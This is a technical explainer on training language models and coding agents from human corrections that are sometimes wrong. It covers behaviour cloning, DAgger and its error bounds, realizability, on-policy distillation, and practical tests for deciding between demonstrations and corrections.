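# Training language models on human corrections that are sometimes wrong: lessons from interactive imitation learning

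## What a correction loop is and how a corrector can fail

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a machine to do a task by copying someone who can already do it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual reason for using these methods, which is that an expert can often show the desired behaviour without knowing how to program it. One of the paper's early examples is ALVINN, a driving system built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s. ALVINN used a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units, which learned to map camera images to driving commands.

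In interactive imitation learning, the learner acts, an expert responds to the situations the learner reaches, and the learner trains on those responses, often over several rounds. Companies that deploy language models now collect similar data when clinicians rewrite machine-drafted notes before signing them and when programmers overrule their coding agents. The methods apply fairly directly to this data, but many of them assume that the expert is right, and that assumption fits the data less well.

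### The vocabulary, at three scales

A *policy* is a rule for choosing what to do next. At each moment the policy faces a *state*, meaning everything it has in front of it, and picks an *action*, which leads to a new state. One complete attempt at the task is a *rollout*, and the number of decisions in a rollout is the *horizon*, H. In ALVINN's case the state was a camera image and the action a driving command. Every action also has a *cost*, for instance 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and a good policy has a low total cost. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define that total, in slightly different notation, as

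$$J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi^t}\left[C_\pi(s)\right]$$

Here $C_\pi(s)$ is the expected cost of what policy $\pi$ does in state $s$, and $d_\pi^t$ is the distribution of states at step $t$ when $\pi$ has made all the earlier decisions. This distribution depends on $\pi$ because a policy's own actions determine which states it will face later. Ross and colleagues use costs where language-model papers mostly use rewards, but the difference is mainly one of sign. An imitation learner usually observes neither costs nor rewards. It learns only from the expert's actions, in the hope that matching them keeps the hidden cost down.

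A language model fits this scheme in more than one way. At the finest scale, each decision is the choice of one token, a word or word fragment. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines the state as the prompt plus all tokens so far, the action as the next token, and the new state as the old one with that token appended. Any reward arrives only with the token that ends the response.

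For an agent that uses tools, a more natural unit is the turn. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng et al., 2025) treats a coding agent's state as the codebase plus the full history of the attempt, and an action as a stretch of reasoning plus a tool call. A hard task can take up to 80 turns. The coarsest unit is the whole response. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu et al., 2026) points out that a single-turn task then becomes a contextual bandit, with one state, one action and nothing afterwards.

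| | One token | One agent turn | One whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Prompt and tokens so far | Task, history and tool results, with the codebase behind them | Prompt or conversation so far |
| Action | The next token | Reasoning and a tool call | The complete answer |
| What follows | The same text, one token longer | Whatever the tool returns | Nothing, or the user's reply |
| Typical horizon | Hundreds or thousands | Tens | One, or the number of replies |

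The same piece of work can therefore have a horizon of one or of several thousand, depending on what counts as a step, and an error rate means little without a stated unit. For example, a reviewer who gets one edit in ten wrong has a different error rate per token.

### Behaviour cloning and the states it misses

The simplest way to imitate is *behaviour cloning*: record the expert's own rollouts as pairs of state $s_i$ and action $a_i$, then train the learner to predict the action from the state. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) gives the loss for language agents as

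$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{i}\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$$

which falls as the model assigns higher probability to what the expert did. For language models this is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. At the token scale the match is exact, since fine-tuning, as *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes it, uses a fixed dataset of prefixes and their correct next tokens. Agent training often mixes the scales. In the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), on an agent that operates graphical interfaces, each training example is one interaction step, but the loss runs token by token over the response. The instruction, the history and the current screen serve only as context.

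Theorists commonly also assume that the expert is *realizable*. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) define this to mean that the policies available to the learner include the expert's. A small model copying a much larger one may well violate this assumption.

Behaviour cloning minimises error on the states the expert visits, but once deployed, the learner has to act in the states it reaches itself. Suppose that in every demonstration the expert opens `billing/tax.py`, finds the bug there and fixes it. The learner opens `reports/tax.py` instead. Its history now contains an irrelevant file, and no demonstration shows how to back out of a wrong file, because the expert never opened one. The learner edits the wrong file, so at the next step the code is damaged as well as the history being misleading.

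This gap between the states in the training data and the states the learner's own actions lead to is called *learner-induced distribution shift*. Lauffer and colleagues note that for language agents, the shift occurs both in the environment and in the model's own text, which the model reads back as input at every later step. In one rollout they print, the student model (the learner) spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug. A stronger model then took over the attempt, found the bug and got a working patch submitted.

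### The forms a human correction takes

Corrections fill the gap by supplying answers for states the learner itself reached. In *relabelling*, the corrector records what they would have done in such a state, while the learner continues with its own action. Ross and colleagues' DAgger algorithm gathers its data this way. Labelling every state takes the corrector substantial effort, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes for robots. The corrector's advice also goes untested, because the next state depends on the learner's action, not the label.

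*On-policy distillation* trains a learner on its own outputs to match a teacher model's probabilities for each next token, so every token gets a label. Human reviewers might at best comment on an occasional turn, so results from this method may not carry over to them.

In a *takeover*, the corrector acts in the learner's place from partway through a rollout. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), on another agent for graphical interfaces, describes human annotators who supervise inside the agent's live rollout and immediately see how the system responds. But after a takeover, the corrector's actions produce the new states, so the data again resembles a demonstration, except that it starts from an awkward state.

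The third form is an edit of a finished draft, made at the scale of the whole response. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a context $x$, a response $y$ and an edited response $y'$, which the user draws from a distribution $q(\cdot\mid x,y)$. The edit depends on the draft as well as the task, so the same user might have produced a different final text from a different draft. An untouched draft counts as an empty edit, which could mean that the user was satisfied or that nobody read the draft closely.

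People can also correct a model by sending a follow-up message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a YES or NO on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and objects that they asked for YES or NO only. The message identifies the fault but contains no corrected answer, so someone has to derive a training target from it. Kleine Buening and colleagues do this by showing the model the complaint and measuring how it changes the probability of each token in the original answer.

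The robotics survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) distinguishes corrective feedback, which tells the learner how to improve, from evaluative feedback, which tells it how well it did. A follow-up such as "Revert that" is closer to evaluative feedback because it gives little information about how to improve. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, classifies pushback by whether the user corrected, rejected, interrupted or redirected the agent. It does not count a message as pushback if the user only adds information the agent could not have had.

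Programmers send a coding agent a follow-up message much more often than they interrupt it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. In the sessions with the agent Claude Code, users pushed back after 45.7% of turns and interrupted 4.5%. A language model labelled the pushback and the developers were early adopters, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, though the ratio of roughly ten to one probably does. Developers also sometimes fix the code themselves. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) observed 19 developers at work and lists "Teach", where the developer tells the agent what to change, separately from "Manual Fix", where the developer changes the code.

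### How a corrector departs from the clean expert

In much of the theory, the same expert supplies the labels and sets the standard for judging the learner. Foster and colleagues do not require the expert to be optimal, but they measure the learner's regret, its shortfall in expected reward, against the policy that produced the training data. A learner that copies its reviewer exactly, mistakes included, therefore has zero regret. But someone who runs a correction loop wants the learner to behave as the reviewer would have without the mistakes.

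Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, split the two jobs. The *clean expert* $\pi^\star$ is the ideal behaviour that the learner should match. The *corrector* is whoever actually answers, and in their model it behaves as

$$\pi^\star_\eta=(1-\eta)\,\pi^\star+\eta\,\nu$$

With probability $1-\eta$ the corrector does what the clean expert would do, and with probability $\eta$ it draws an action from a noise distribution $\nu$. The learner sees only actions from this mixture but is still judged against the clean expert, $\pi^\star$. The experiments use artificial correctors, such as a model that solves school mathematics problems at a sampling temperature of 4, which makes its output very erratic. People deviate from the clean expert in more ways than this formula covers. In robotics, *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) tests a training method on noisy,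 inconsistent, relative and partial feedback. For language models, it helps to distinguish four kinds of deviation.

A *random slip* is an error that varies from one occasion to the next. For example, a reviewer who means to send a coding agent to line 140 might type 104. The reviewer would most likely give the right number if asked again, and a colleague would be unlikely to make the same typo.

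A *systematic error* recurs whenever the same kind of state comes up. For example, a reviewer might believe that a server's log files record local time when they record UTC. Every time the agent correctly converts the timestamps, the reviewer deletes the conversion. Asking the reviewer again gives the same answer, and so may asking a colleague who learned the system from the same outdated manual.

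Sriraman and colleagues' analysis shows why it matters whether a corrector's errors are spread out or concentrated on one wrong action. Suppose a clean expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the corrector's answer is noise with probability $\eta$. The expert's action then appears with probability at least $1-\eta$. If no single wrong action receives more than a share $\rho$ of the noise, each wrong action appears with probability at most $\eta\rho$. The expert's action therefore leads by at least $1-\eta(1+\rho)$, and the number of interactions needed grows as this lead shrinks. For example, if a corrector errs 60% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong actions, each gets 6% of the answers and the right action is still the most common at 40%, but if all the errors fall on one wrong action, that action is the most common at 60%.

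Their model applies one error rate to all states, but a false belief causes errors only where it applies. The reviewer with the log files may be wrong about timestamps every time and right about everything else. An average error rate can't distinguish this reviewer from one who makes scattered typos.

A *partial correction* improves the output but leaves other faults in place. For example, a user might fix the wrong date in a drafted email but miss that the draft also promises an attachment that does not exist. The edited email is better than the draft, so a record can accurately rank it higher but should not present it as the right answer. Misra and colleagues raise this possibility when they compare training methods, but they use simulated users, so their work does not establish how often real people make partial corrections.

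An *ungrounded edit* relies on information that the learner was not given. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician who edits a drafted summary to include recent laboratory results that were missing from the model's inputs. Even if the addition is true, it departs from the clean expert, because the clean expert has to work from the learner's state, and the only way to produce the numbers from that state is to make them up. In a corpus of 30,000 patient encounters from a commercial note-drafting product, Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the notes edited by clinicians contain at least one ungrounded edit. This figure counts notes, so the share of individual edits that are ungrounded could be much lower.

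The boundaries between kinds of failure are not always sharp, and one correction can fail in two ways at once. Edits that reflect taste are particularly hard to classify. Jeong and colleagues distinguish "personal" edits, such as a preference for bullet points over prose, which recur as reliably as any systematic error. Whether these edits are errors depends on whether the clean expert is supposed to suit one clinician or all of them.

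### A coding agent with fallible reviewers

The later arithmetic uses the example of a coding agent that takes 50 steps per task, so H = 50. Each step is one agent turn, and the state at each step is the task description plus everything the agent has written and every tool result so far. Human reviewers correct the agent, and 10% of their corrections are wrong, meaning that they differ from what the clean expert would have done in that state.

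Both numbers are round figures chosen for convenience, not measurements. The 10% is a share of corrections, not steps, so the amount of bad data depends on how many steps the reviewers correct. The set-up also doesn't specify whether the reviewers relabel, take over or edit, or whether they make scattered errors or repeat the same one.

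## Deciding whether the model needs corrections on its own outputs

The coding agent's reviewers could either solve tasks themselves, so that the agent learns from finished demonstrations, or correct the agent's own attempts. Demonstrations are easier to organise because nobody has to run the current model before the reviewers start, but corrections cover states that no demonstration contains. Since about 2010, the usual advice in imitation learning has been to collect corrections, mainly because of a bound on how fast copying errors can multiply. Newer results show that this advice depends heavily on whether the learner can copy the expert at all.

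Most of this theory assumes a corrector who is never wrong, so "expert" below means both the corrector and the clean expert.

### How copying errors multiply

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much harm a small copying error can do once the learner acts alone. Let $e$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states in the expert's own rollouts, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then

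$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^\star)+H^2e$$

One factor of $H$ comes from the number of steps at which the agent can make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a single mistake can spoil. The coding agent has H = 50. If it disagrees with the expert in 1% of the states the expert visits (e = 0.01), the extra cost can reach 2,500 × 0.01 = 25, half the maximum cost of 50.

The agent only reaches this ceiling if its mistakes come as early as possible. An average error of 0.01 over 50 steps amounts to half a mistake per rollout. If every mistake fell on the first step, half of the rollouts would start with a mistake. An agent that never recovered would lose all 50 steps in those rollouts, or 25 steps per rollout on average. With the same error rate spread evenly over the steps, it would lose about 11. The bound has to allow for agents that never recover because $e$ measures errors only in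 states from the expert's rollouts.

### DAgger and its guarantee

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is Ross and colleagues' method for training the learner on the states it will actually meet. It works in rounds:

1. The expert completes some rollouts and the learner trains on them. This round is ordinary behaviour cloning.
2. The learner acts in new rollouts. The expert may choose the action at a fraction of the steps, as long as that fraction shrinks towards zero over the rounds.
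3. The expert relabels every state along the way.
4. The new pairs of states and answers join all the earlier ones, and the next policy trains on the whole collection.
5. After N rounds, the policy that does best on validation becomes the final one.

The collection has to keep growing because the guarantee comes from *no-regret learning*, a branch of theory about making repeated predictions when the data keeps changing. Write $\ell_i(\pi)$ for the average loss of policy $\pi$, measured against the expert's answers, in the states that round $i$'s policy $\pi_i$ produces. A training method has no regret if

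$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)-\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)\le\gamma_N$$

where $\gamma_N$ shrinks to zero as the rounds go on. The first term averages each policy's loss in its own states, which did not exist when that policy trained. The second term is the loss of the single policy that, with hindsight, fits all the rounds best. Call that loss $e_N$. The average loss is then at most $e_N+\gamma_N$, and the best policy in the sequence can't be worse than the average. So at least one of the policies has a low error rate in the states that it itself produces, which is something behaviour cloning could not promise. Retraining on all the data so far has no regret under suitable conditions, whereas retraining on the latest round alone might swing back and forth between policies.

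A low error rate in the learner's own states still has to become a low total cost, and this depends on *recoverability*. Let $Q_k(s,a)$ be the total cost over the last $k$ steps if someone takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert does everything afterwards. The recoverability constant $u$ is a number such that

$$Q_k(s,a)-Q_k(s,\pi^\star)\le u$$

for every action and every state the learner can reach. In words, $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert cleans up after it. When the coding agent opens an irrelevant file, an expert might lose that step and one more to get back on track, which gives u = 2. If the agent deletes the only copy of a database, even the expert can't finish the task, and $u$ could be as large as 50.

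To get from $u$ to a bound, imagine that the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes the task. At t = 0 the expert does everything, and at t = 50 the learner does. Each increase of $t$ by one hands over a single decision, which differs from the expert's with probability $e$ on average and then costs at most $u$. Fifty such changes cost at most $uHe$ in total. Ross and colleagues combine this with the no-regret argument and obtain, for the best policy $\hat\pi$ in the sequence,

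$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^\star)+uHe_N+O(1)$$

If we ignore the constant term, the coding agent's bound is 2 × 50 × 0.01 = 1 when $u$ is 2, compared with 25 for behaviour cloning. If $u$ is 50, the bound rises to 25, which is no better than behaviour cloning's.

The comparison of 25 with 1 favours DAgger because it assumes the same error rate for both methods. For behaviour cloning, $e$ is the error on states the expert reaches. For DAgger, $e_N$ is the error on a mixture that includes states the learner's mistakes lead to, where matching the expert may well be harder. DAgger's bound would rise to 5 if $e_N$ were 0.05, and would equal behaviour cloning's 25 if $e_N$ were 0.25.

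The guarantee also requires on the order of $uH$ rounds, or about 100 for the coding agent, ignoring constants and logarithms. Few companies would retrain a language model and call back its reviewers that many times. The proof also assumes that the loss function is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), which a neural network's loss is not. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect an advantage for language models, but it does not guarantee one.

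In practice, Ross and colleagues did see a large advantage for DAgger over training on demonstrations alone. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human expert supplied the steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. With demonstrations alone, more laps did not help, because they were nearly all alike and showed little about recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track altogether after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so a learner trained only on its demonstrations often got stuck right up against one.

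In the same experiment, early DAgger policies also got stuck and filled the dataset with near-identical states from one spot. Sharing control with the expert, which is optional in step 2, helped slightly. When the expert acted half the time in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on, the average distance per stage was 3,030, compared with 2,980 when the learner acted alone. On a handwriting task, where the learner's past predictions affected only one small part of its input, DAgger improved modestly on ordinary training, from 83.6% to 85.5% of characters correct.

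The learners in both games were very simple. The kart's steering was a linear function of a shrunken image, and a separate linear classifier controlled each of Mario's four buttons. Neither model could plausibly represent what its expert was doing, so the experiments can't show whether DAgger helped by stopping errors from multiplying or by helping a weak learner find a good policy among those it could represent.

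### When demonstrations are enough

Foster and colleagues challenged the case for interaction by analysing behaviour cloning with the log loss, the loss that language models already use in fine-tuning. They assume that the expert is realizable. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result as follows. After training on $n$ expert rollouts, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

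$$D_H^2(\hat\pi,\pi^\star)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner could represent, and $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Both distributions are over complete rollouts, not single steps. If the total reward for a rollout lies between 0 and 1, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most $D_H$. The horizon does not appear in either statement. It could enter through $|\Pi|$, for instance if the learner used separate parameters for each step, but a language model uses the same weights at every step.

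The older bound still holds. Ross and Bagnell take the per-step error as given and calculate the resulting penalty over the whole task, whereas Foster and colleagues calculate how much error remains after $n$ demonstrations. A longer task gives the learner more chances to go wrong, but each demonstration also contains more labelled decisions, and in this setting the two effects roughly cancel. Suppose that training leaves the coding agent with a 10% chance of departing from a deterministic expert anywhere in its 50 steps. The error rate is then about 0.002 per step, and the quadratic bound gives a penalty of 2,500 × 0.002 = 5, which is again 10% of the maximum of 50.

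The scale of the reward explains the rest of the apparent conflict. If a model can lose 1 point of reward at every step, it can lose more in total on a longer task. But in many language-model tasks, the total reward is at most 1 however many steps the model takes, because a patch either passes its tests or fails them and a mathematical answer is either right or wrong.

Under the same assumptions, Foster and colleagues show that methods like DAgger have no statistical advantage over log-loss behaviour cloning in the worst case. These methods could still have an advantage on particular problems, or because they make optimisation easier. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, looked for such an advantage in language models and did not find one.

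Zhang and colleagues ran experiments on three sets of mathematical tasks. In Countdown, the model combines a few given numbers to reach a target number. GSM8K contains school word problems. DeepScaleR contains harder problems, and they used the MATH benchmark and AIME, an American competition, to evaluate models trained on it. For each set, they created an expert by training a small base model of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. They then trained the original base model to imitate this expert. Because the learner and the expert have the same architecture, some setting of the learner's weights reproduces the expert exactly, which makes the expert realizable.

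Fine-tuning on the expert's sampled solutions was enough to match the expert on all three. On-policy distillation, in which the learner wrote the solutions and the expert scored them, did not improve accuracy further or speed up learning. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned learners on non-realizable sources. They used ground-truth solutions for Countdown and, for the GSM8K word problems, the output of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves over 95% of them. These learners ended well below their experts. They also did much worse on Countdown problems with larger numbers than in training. Those trained on GSM8K lost more than 2 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while learners with a realizable expert lost at most about half a point.

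The evidence for the realizable case is fairly convincing because the comparison is direct. For the non-realizable case, Zhang and colleagues show that fine-tuning fails but rely on earlier papers for the claim that on-policy distillation does better. An expert that started as the learner's own base model probably writes much as the learner does, so the contrast between the two cases could reflect how familiar the data looks as well as whether the learner can copy the expert. In all of these experiments, models or answer keys supplied the corrections, not people.

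### An obstacle that appears with one decision

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a learner that can't represent its expert may struggle to learn from demonstrations even when H = 1 and errors can't multiply. Suppose a type of problem can be solved by either a short proof or a long search. The expert gives the proof 99 times in 100 and otherwise uses the search. The learner is too weak to produce the proof. It can run the correct search or a similar-looking one that gives the wrong answer, but it doesn't know which is which. Both of the expert's methods earn full reward, so the learner could also earn full reward by always running the correct search. But 99 in 100 demonstrations show only the proof, which the learner can't produce.

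The general result uses a coverage coefficient $C$, the largest ratio between the probability that the best learner policy gives to a response and the probability that the expert gives to it. In the example C is 100. For any method that learns from $N$ demonstrations alone, there are problems on which the expected shortfall in reward is at least of the order of

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{C\log|\Pi|}{N}\right\}$$

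If the expert is realizable, C is 1. Otherwise C can be arbitrarily large, and the learner needs more demonstrations as it grows. The problem is easier for a learner that can query the expert. It tries both searches and asks what probability the expert assigns to each, which is 1 in 100 for the correct search and zero for the wrong one.

This argument only partly applies to human correctors. A teacher model can report its probability for any response, but a person can't. Also, when the whole response counts as one action, the state is just the prompt. A reviewer who discards the learner's failed search and writes out the short proof therefore produces another demonstration of the unusable kind, even though they started from the learner's output. To help, the reviewer would have to judge the learner's search or correct it while keeping it a search.

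Even a teacher that can score every response may mislead the learner. Zhang and colleagues split the expert's signal about a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ into parts:

$$f(\pi^\star(y\mid x))=\alpha\,r(x,y)+h(x,y)+b(x)$$

Here $f$ rescales the expert's probability (on-policy distillation uses the logarithm), $r$ is the true reward, $h$ is everything else the expert prefers, and $b$ depends only on the prompt. This split is always possible. The assumption is that, among policies in the learner's class that score within a margin $m$ of a good reference policy on the expert's signal, none exceeds the reference on $h$ by more than some amount $\delta$. Then any policy within $m$ of the best available score earns at most $(m+\delta)/\alpha$ less reward than the reference does. In other words, the learner must not be able to score well with the expert without doing the task. The condition would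 fail for a coding agent if the expert liked tidy commit messages and those were easier for the agent to write than working patches.

The condition can hold because the expert cares about little except the reward, or because the learner can't act on the expert's other preferences. For example, if an expert prefers short answers but every competent policy available to the learner requires long ones, that preference doesn't favour one competent policy over another.

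Zhang and colleagues distilled two 7-billion-parameter teachers into the same 1.5-billion-parameter learner. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B raised the learner's average AIME score from 25.0% to 32.8%, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B raised it only to 27.1%. The estimated bound was smaller for the better teacher, as the theory predicts. But the comparison covers only two teachers, and the estimate used saved checkpoints from the same training runs, so the bound does not yet offer a way to choose a teacher in advance.

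Rohatgi and colleagues had already studied *misspecification*, where the expert is not realizable, and their conclusions seem at first to point the other way. They measure the learner's squared distance from the expert as a multiple of the smallest squared distance achieved by any policy in its class. For ordinary log-loss training, this multiple can grow in proportion to the horizon. With 50 steps, the learner's squared distance could be on the order of 0.5 when the best possible is 0.01. So errors can grow with the length of the task when the learner can't copy the expert, although Foster and colleagues had ruled this out for realizable experts.

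Interaction does not always prevent this growth. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that it can occur with any method that fits a policy step by step, including Forward, a predecessor of DAgger that trains a separate policy for each step on the states its earlier policies produce. They leave open whether other interactive methods avoid it. But the proof uses an example in which the best squared distance is only $2^{-H}$, so for a task of 50 steps even 50 times that distance is negligible. They also show that a different way of learning from demonstrations, the ρ-estimator, keeps the multiple constant whatever the horizon. It requires too much computation for realistic models, but the result proves that demonstrations alone contain enough information to get nearly as close to the expert as the learner's class allows.

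This result can be consistent with Zhang and colleagues' proof that demonstrations can be badly insufficient, because Rohatgi and colleagues measure distance from the expert and Zhang and colleagues measure reward. In the example of the proof and the search, a learner that always runs the correct search earns full reward, yet its squared Hellinger distance from the expert is 1.8 out of a maximum of 2. A guarantee that the distance is close to 1.8 therefore permits almost any behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found a milder gap between the two measures in real models. When they compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a much smaller model distilled from it, the distributions of response length differed by 30%, while accuracy on AIME differed by 5.5 percentage points.

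Someone running a correction loop usually cares about reward, so Zhang and colleagues' measure is more relevant here. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) similarly argue for interaction because a learner that can't copy the expert has to make some mistakes, and it needs to act in the environment to find out which ones greatly reduce reward.

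A controlled comparison by Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, gives a reason not to rely on model size alone when deciding whether a model needs corrections on its own outputs. They distilled 8-billion-parameter teachers into 1-billion-parameter learners and varied only a few settings, including whether the learner or the teacher wrote the training text. Averaged over medical, scientific and arithmetic tasks, the best accuracy was 72% with the learner's text and 73% with the teacher's. The choice of loss mattered more. With forward KL, which penalises the learner for neglecting tokens the teacher favours, accuracy was 71–73% in every configuration. With reverse KL, which penalises the learner for favouring tokens the teacher finds unlikely, it ranged from 35% to 72%. Training on the learner's own text improved results on harder versions of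 Countdown, but the gain did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

These results probably don't refute Zhang and colleagues. Piskorz and colleagues' teachers supplied their full probabilities for every token, even in text they wrote themselves, so the learner also received information about the less likely alternatives. Human demonstrations show only one choice at each step. The experiment closest to a human correction loop would compare plain fine-tuning on demonstrations with plain fine-tuning on relabelled states, and neither paper includes it.

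### Choosing for a particular project

Corrections on the learner's own outputs are most likely to be worth collecting when the learner can't copy the corrector well, the task takes many steps, and a competent person could still rescue most failing attempts. The first condition matters most, because without it the best current theory and experiments show no clear advantage for interaction. A learner can probably never copy a human expert exactly, since experts bring knowledge and habits from outside the prompt. But a small enough mismatch need not matter. Rohatgi and colleagues note that log-loss training avoids error growing with the number of steps if the expert is close to the learner's class in a strict sense, which requires the learner to give reasonable probability to everything the expert might do.

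Long tasks strengthen the case for correcting the model's own outputs less than the quadratic bound suggests. Length matters mostly when the learner can't copy the expert. It also has a drawback, since Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* that the teacher's signal becomes fragile on long rollouts that drift away from text the teacher would normally see.

Recoverability also affects which attempts are worth correcting. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that on-policy distillation lowered accuracy in all eight configurations when it used only competition problems the learner currently failed. The same pipeline gained 4.6 points when training did not concentrate on failures. The correctors were teacher models scoring tokens, and a person who can write "this approach is hopeless, start again" might do better. Still,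 a sensible first batch would mix failures with attempts that the learner got at least partly right.

A team can check most of this before hiring many reviewers. The cheapest test uses only existing demonstrations. The team trains the model on a quarter of them, then half, then all, and plots success on held-out tasks. If the curve is still rising, more demonstrations will probably help. If it levels off well below the expert's performance, the model resembles the Tux Kart learner, which did not improve with extra laps.

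The next test is to measure how often the agent makes mistakes in the expert's states and in its own. Reviewers look at single steps from both kinds of rollout, without knowing which is which, and mark the mistakes they would have corrected. They should not mark a step just because they would have done something different, since a coding task often has several good next steps. Suppose the agent's true error rate is 1% in the expert's states and 10% in its own. If 10% of the reviewers' judgements are wrong, the measured rates will be about 11% and 18%. The difference between the rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone, and 400 steps of each kind, each from a different rollout, would normally be enough to detect it. This assumes that reviewers are equally accurate in both kinds of state, which may be optimistic when the agent's earlier steps have left its work disorganized.

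An expert can estimate recoverability almost directly from its definition by taking a few dozen rollouts in which the learner made a clear mistake and finishing each one twice, once from just before the mistake and once from just after. The difference between the two results shows how much the mistake hurt the outcome. A strong model can do much of this work, since the purpose is only to find out whether recovery is possible. The constant $u$ is a worst case, so the most harmful mistakes matter as well as the average.

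| What the tests show | Probable best use of reviewers |
|---|---|
| Success still rises with more demonstrations | More demonstrations |
| Success has levelled off, errors are more common in the learner's own states, and experts can rescue most attempts | Corrections on the learner's outputs |
| Success has levelled off and experts can't rescue most attempts | Stopping the learner before costly actions |
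| Success has levelled off and errors are equally common in both kinds of state | Edits that stay close to the learner's own answers, or a larger learner |

If the tests favour corrections, a small trial can show whether they are worth the reviewers' time. The trial trains two copies of the same model, one on new demonstrations and the other on corrections of its own attempts, with equal reviewer time for each. Matching hours is fairer than matching examples, because a reviewer may have to read a 50-step attempt before writing a correction. Each copy needs its own search over learning rates, since Piskorz and colleagues found that such settings can matter more than who wrote the training text. Telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes roughly 360 held-out tasks per copy, which requires little effort if automatic tests do the scoring. Some of those tasks should be harder than the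 training tasks, because Piskorz and colleagues saw an advantage for the learner's own text on harder tasks.

Companies whose users edit drafts or overrule agents already receive corrections on the model's outputs, so their trial should instead test whether adding some demonstrations improves on using those corrections alone. After each update, the stored corrections come from states that an earlier model reached, which the new model may no longer reach.

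## Choosing when the corrector steps in and for how long

A team that corrects the model's own attempts still has to choose the steps at which a reviewer acts. The coding agent from the earlier example opens `reports/tax.py` when the bug is in `billing/tax.py`. If it does so at step 12 of 50 and edits the file at step 13, a reviewer could write a better action for each of the 50 steps, share the turns with the agent, take over for a while, or send the agent back to step 12 and correct only that step. Each choice puts different states into the training data.

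DAgger's guarantee is a useful standard for comparing these procedures. It requires the expert's answer in every state the learner reaches, an expert share of control that shrinks to zero, and a training method that does well on all the rounds together. The less demanding procedures each relax some of these requirements. The corrector was another model in all the language-model experiments below, and only the driving and robotics experiments used people.

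### Relabelling every step or sharing the turns

Relabelling every step keeps the whole guarantee if the labels are right. The data covers exactly the states the agent reached, including steps 14 to 50, where the code is already damaged. But the reviewer has to write 50 untested answers, which probably makes the labels worse.

Lauffer and colleagues decided against relabelling for two reasons. First, unit tests can check a finished patch but not a single suggested action that nobody carries out. Second, training on relabelled turns is less efficient. When an expert finishes a rollout, each of its turns becomes context for the next, so the learner can train on all of them in one pass over the text. Relabelled turns don't form a continuous text, because each new state follows from the learner's action, not the label.

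Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, kept the labels and reduced the second problem by packing together training examples that share a history. A teacher model writes an action at every turn, and the agent carries out either that action or the learner's, chosen by a weighted coin toss. The learner trains on the teacher's action either way. The agent carried out the teacher's action at every turn in the first round, at 80% of turns in the second, and at 60% in the remaining three.

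Because the teacher's share of turns never fell below 60%, the learner rarely had to continue after a long series of its own mistakes. The chance that it took any given five turns in a row alone was only about 1%. Any guarantee would therefore apply to an agent with a teacher's help on most turns, not to the learner on its own. Li and colleagues also updated the learner on each new batch of rollouts instead of retraining on everything collected so far.

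They tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, each scored by whether the agent's patch passes hidden tests. The learners had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. The table shows the share of issues resolved, out of the 466 that would build on their system.

| Training method | 4B learner | 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
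| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on successful demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner starts, teacher finishes, teacher labels every turn | 24.5% | 27.3% |
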